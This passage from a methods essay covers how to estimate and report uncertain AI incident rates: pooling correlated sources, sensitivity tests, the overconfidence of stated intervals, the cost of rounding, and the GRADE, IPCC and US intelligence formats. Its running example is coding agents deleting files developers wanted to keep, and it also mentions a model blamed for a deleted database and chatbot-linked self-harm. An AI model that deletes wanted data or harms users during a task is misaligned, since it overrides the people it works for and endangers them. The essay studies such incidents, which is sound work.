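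2. Is the effective number of sources above two? If it is about one, publish the figure as that source's own, with a range based on its known flaws. If it is between one and two, publish a range with a stated allowance for shared error, because the spread between the reports will not reveal it.
3. Does the answer survive the removal of any one source, and any plausible shared bias? If it doesn't, publish a range that covers the different results. If the sources fall into groups that differ for a known reason, show the groups as well. Abstain if the range spans more than two orders of magnitude, unless one end of it settles the decision.
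4. Would the decision at hand change within the interval? If it wouldn't, one number is enough for the headline, with the interval beside it. If it would, publish the range and state where the decision threshold lies.

In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues obtained figures for 2025 that range from four harms in the OECD's monitor to about 4 million estimated from data on use. The database counts are only lower limits, so combining them with the 4 million in one range would exaggerate the uncertainty. The estimator should instead publish the 4 million with its own range, and the lower limits next to it.

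The Loss of Control Observatory's count of 306 incidents for July 2026 fails the second question, so a careful writer would attribute the figure to the observatory, no matter how many outlets repeated it.

Whether to give one number or a range can depend on who will use the estimate. The five investigators' pooled probability that the model was to blame for the deleted database ran from 0.53 to 0.997, depending on the pooling rule and the base rate. A company that withdraws a model when it is more likely than not to blame can act on a single figure of 0.76, because the whole range is above 0.5. An insurer that pays only when the probability is above 0.9 can't, because whether it is depends on how much evidence the investigators shared.

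### The procedure applied to the deleted files

Suppose a regulator will act if coding agents delete wanted files in more than 10 of every million sessions. The regulator is asking about coding agents in general, so all four converted rates are relevant. Companies A and B both rely on complaints, so their errors may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.9 and all four reports are equally uncertain, the reports provide about as much information as three independent ones. The estimate therefore passes the first two questions.

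The table shows a test of it on the third. The test starts from the pooled rate, adjusted for an assumed detection rate of 40% at both companies.

| Change to the analysis | Pooled rate per million sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| Leave out Company A | 12.2 |
| Leave out Company B | 10.6 |
| Leave out the survey | 9.1 |
| Leave out the audit | 7.7 |
| Halve the survey's rate, because half its cases are false | 8.2 |
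| Companies detect 20% of deletions | 13.8 |
| Companies detect 80% of deletions | 6.9 |

The results fall on both sides of 10, so the estimate fails the test for giving one number. The 95% intervals for detection rates of 20%, 40% and 80% together run from 1.5 to 32 per million. The top of that range is 21 times the bottom, well below the limit for giving no number, so the estimator should publish the range. The four original rates should appear beside it, because the two lowest have a known reason to be low. The figure of 9.7 should appear only in the table.

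A narrower question can still have a firm answer. The audited teams are above the threshold even at the lower limit of 19 per million, whatever the rate is elsewhere.

### Stated intervals are usually too narrow

Physicists measure the same constants repeatedly, so we can check old error bars against better data. Henrion and Fischhoff did this in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) and found that reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one, which should happen 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened about 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the data.

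A reprint of the study, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012), describes two cases. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In the other, six measurements of a particle physics quantity made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from their average by about seven standard deviations.

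*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than two combined standard errors in 4.6% of comparisons. The actual figure was 16% in particle physics and 18% in medicine. Some of the excess in medicine is probably real, because trials of the same treatment enrol different patients. Laboratories that measured the same thing without knowing what result to expect disagreed by this much in 35% of comparisons, and real differences are a much weaker explanation for their disagreement.

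In Bailey's data on medicine, a range must extend 3.5 standard errors either way, instead of 1.96, to cover 95% of the differences. If estimates of incident rates are no more reliable than those in medicine, Company A's range from counting error should widen from 1.4 to 3.0 per million to 1.0 to 4.0 per million. Even the wider range is far below the audit's rate of 20.

Ranges based on judgement do no better. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) cites an experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the truth. Only a third of the true values fell inside the ranges. Alpert and Raiffa doubted that telling people to widen their ranges would be enough, because the errors varied so much between questions and between people. The assessors' range of 20% to 80% for the companies' detection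 rate is also based on judgement. Weather forecasters are an exception, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to long practice on similar events and rapid feedback, but people who estimate AI incidents get hardly any feedback.

Intervals that are too narrow can also make further research look less valuable than it is. In an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, put here in dollars, a rule brings benefits of $1 million, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from −$3 million (a saving) to $3 million. Learning the cost in advance would be worth $333,000 on average, because the regulator could drop the rule if the cost exceeded the benefit. An overconfident analyst who puts the cost within $1.5 million of zero would value the same information at $42,000, and one who puts it within $1 million would value it at nothing. Overconfidence can make research look more valuable in some problems,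 but Hammitt and Shlyakhter expect it to make research look less valuable in many analyses of risk.

### Exact figures from official bodies

Some publishers give a single number with no interval. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Charles Manski (2018) calls this "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that the evidence can't support. A leading example is the US Congressional Budget Office. In 2010 it predicted that a health-care law and a companion bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and the press largely treated the figure as fact. In 2017 the office conceded that its estimates for a bill to repeal parts of that law were uncertain, but still gave a single figure of $337 billion. Manski cites another economist's remark that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest analyst could often report half or twice the published number.

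He suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. People who work with clients and politicians have told him that their audiences want one number. He documents missing intervals and, unlike Henrion and Fischhoff, does not count how often the figures turned out wrong.

Manski also criticises researchers who replace the quantity people need with one they can state exactly, and he gives meta-analysis of dissimilar studies as one example. The unadjusted average of 6.2 deletions per million is such a replacement, because the regulator needs the rate across all sessions.

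Manski's *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015) separates three kinds of uncertainty, all present in the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as data arrive, as when late additions raised the total from 362 to about 436. Permanent uncertainty remains because some incidents will never reach the database. Conceptual uncertainty is about what the figure means, such as whether an alleged harm should count.

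Economic statistics offer a model for reporting transitory uncertainty. The US government revises its first estimate of quarterly economic growth after two and three months, then annually and every five years, according to a column by Manski on VoxEU. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* explains that the Bank of England's chart of economic growth shows a range for past years as well as future ones because the bank expects revisions. Beside each year's total, an incident database could likewise print how much earlier totals grew after publication.

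### What rounding costs

The opposite mistake is to be vaguer than the evidence requires. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how vagueness affects accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions for the Good Judgment Project. They sorted the probabilities into a few bins, replaced each probability with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. Seven bins correspond to the verbal terms that US intelligence agencies use, three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge that".

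| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 6.1% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small absolute loss is a large percentage of the score. For everyone else, the seven terms worsened scores very little, and most of the loss came from coarser scales. The results also don't justify very fine distinctions. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins a person's forecasts could reliably fill, and the average superforecaster managed about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. Their test was deliberately conservative, so the true number may be higher.

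The forecasts were about political events whose outcomes became known 76 days later on average. Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the past and present to be easier than forecasts, but they had no data on this. An investigator who estimates the cause of an AI incident may never learn the true cause, and so may never develop the skill that makes fine distinctions worthwhile.

Readers who get no number will supply their own. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. This is one anecdote, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, but an estimate of "a fair number of deleted files" would leave as much room for misunderstanding.

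Rounding an estimate also creates errors for other people who use it in their own work. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that rounding a risk of 12% to 10% introduces an error of one sixth into every later calculation. He prefers to keep the 12% and state its resilience, which is how much it would be likely to change with more evidence.

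### Where the two findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between the two findings disappears if an estimator gives a probability as a single number and a quantity, such as a rate, as a range. A probability of 0.76 that the model was to blame already expresses uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, but a rate of 9.7 deletions per million needs an interval to show how uncertain it is. Friedman and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they accept single figures for uncertain probabilities and reject them for uncertain quantities.

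Rounding wouldn't fix the overconfidence that Henrion and Fischhoff found. If an interval of 5.1 to 7.5 is too narrow, changing it to "5 to 8" barely helps. The solution is to include the missing sources of error when calculating the interval, and its ends can then keep two digits.

The findings conflict over extreme probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their bins, the typical score for the whole group improved by 0.5%, but the average score got worse. Many ordinary forecasters had apparently been too certain, as the physicists were. For superforecasters, rounding the extreme forecasts made both scores much worse. Someone without a tested record who puts the probability of a cause at 99% should therefore explain what evidence excludes the alternatives, or give a less extreme probability.

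### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does not reduce trust in the publisher, though publishers may fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including a preregistered replication. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw numerical uncertainty became less confident in the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. Any loss of trust came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment on 10,519 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a numerical range again did not reduce trust in the source.

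These results support printing a minimum and maximum rather than a vague warning that figures are uncertain. They give weaker support for a range as wide as 1.5 to 32, since the ranges in official statistics are usually much narrower. Companies and campaigners may also quote whichever end of the range suits them, and experiments with ordinary readers don't test for that.

### Three formats for stating confidence

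Readers can't tell from an interval how good the evidence behind it is. Medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis each have a standard vocabulary for describing the quality of evidence.

Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Assessors lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. They can raise it in some cases, such as when an effect is very large.

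The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on the agreement between sources (low, medium or high). Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The IPCC normally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence.

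The US intelligence standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also separates likelihood from confidence. Its seven likelihood terms include "unlikely" (20% to 45%), "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). Confidence describes how sound the basis for the judgement is. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts also confuse them. For example, Friedman and colleagues note that the key judgements of a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election used confidence levels but none of the likelihood terms in the report's own glossary.

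The formats describe the deleted files differently. The likelihood terms in the table depend on treating the interval around each pooled rate as a probability distribution.

| Format | Result for the running example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Very low certainty | Complaints miss cases, rates differ tenfold, audited teams may be unusual, and the interval includes the threshold |
| IPCC | Very low confidence, no likelihood term | Limited evidence and low agreement |
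| US intelligence standard | Roughly even chance that the rate exceeds 10 per million; low confidence | The chance is 47% if the companies detect 40% of deletions, 94% if they detect 20% and 25% if they detect 80% |

GRADE is the most useful format for someone who wants to improve the evidence, because it lists each weakness. The intelligence standard is the most useful for the regulator, who needs to know whether the rate exceeds 10. But "roughly even chance" would mislead without the statement about confidence, because a plausible change in one assumption turns it into "very likely" or "unlikely". The IPCC's use of agreement is risky for AI incidents, because sources often agree as a result of copying one another. An estimator who uses the IPCC's approach should judge agreement only after allowing for shared sources.

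Mengesha and colleagues give a whole result only as much confidence as its least certain input, which is a sensible default here too. The survey and the audit may be sound, but the conclusion depends on the companies' detection rate, which is little more than a guess.

A statement of the result could combine the best parts of the three formats:

> From January to June 2026, in between 1.5 and 32 of every million sessions where a coding agent could delete files, it deleted one that the developer wanted to keep. Four sources gave rates of 2, 3, 12 and 20 per million. The two lowest come from companies that learn of deletions only through complaints, and the range assumes that these companies detect 20% to 80% of cases. There is a roughly even chance (47%) that the true rate is above 10 per million, the level at which the regulator would act. Confidence in that judgement is low because the chance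 could be from 25% to 94%, depending on how many cases the companies miss.

### What others need to check the estimate

A critic should be able to repeat the calculation and change any part of it. That requires six things besides the data and code:

- **The protocol**, with the date on which the estimators fixed it. It should contain the target quantity, the rules for including reports, the pooling method and the decision threshold. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the estimators changed the definition after seeing the counts.
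- **The source map**, which shows who drew on whom and which reports share a method, a definition or a funder.
- **The excluded reports**, with reasons. In the example these are a third company's 25 complaints, which came without a number of sessions, and a stress test whose conditions were far from ordinary use.
- **The adjustments**, including each assessor's own range for the detection rate as well as the combined one.
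- **The sensitivity table**, which shows the result without each source and under each disputed assumption.
- **The result that would change the conclusion**, stated before anyone looks for it.

Some logs will be confidential. For those, the estimators can publish counts and codes without names and let an outside auditor check them against the original logs.

Finding out which new result would change the conclusion takes some calculation. A check of the companies' logs might show that both detect 40% of deletions, with a range of 28% to 54%. The range for the pooled rate would then shrink only to about 2.5 to 28 per million, because the four sources would still disagree. An audit of 5 million sessions, drawn at random from all coding agents, would be much more informative. If the rate were exactly at the threshold of 10 per million, the audit would find about 50 deletions. If it found 64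 or more, the 95% interval from counting error would be entirely above the threshold, and if it found 36 or fewer, entirely below. A count between 37 and 63 would leave the regulator's question open.
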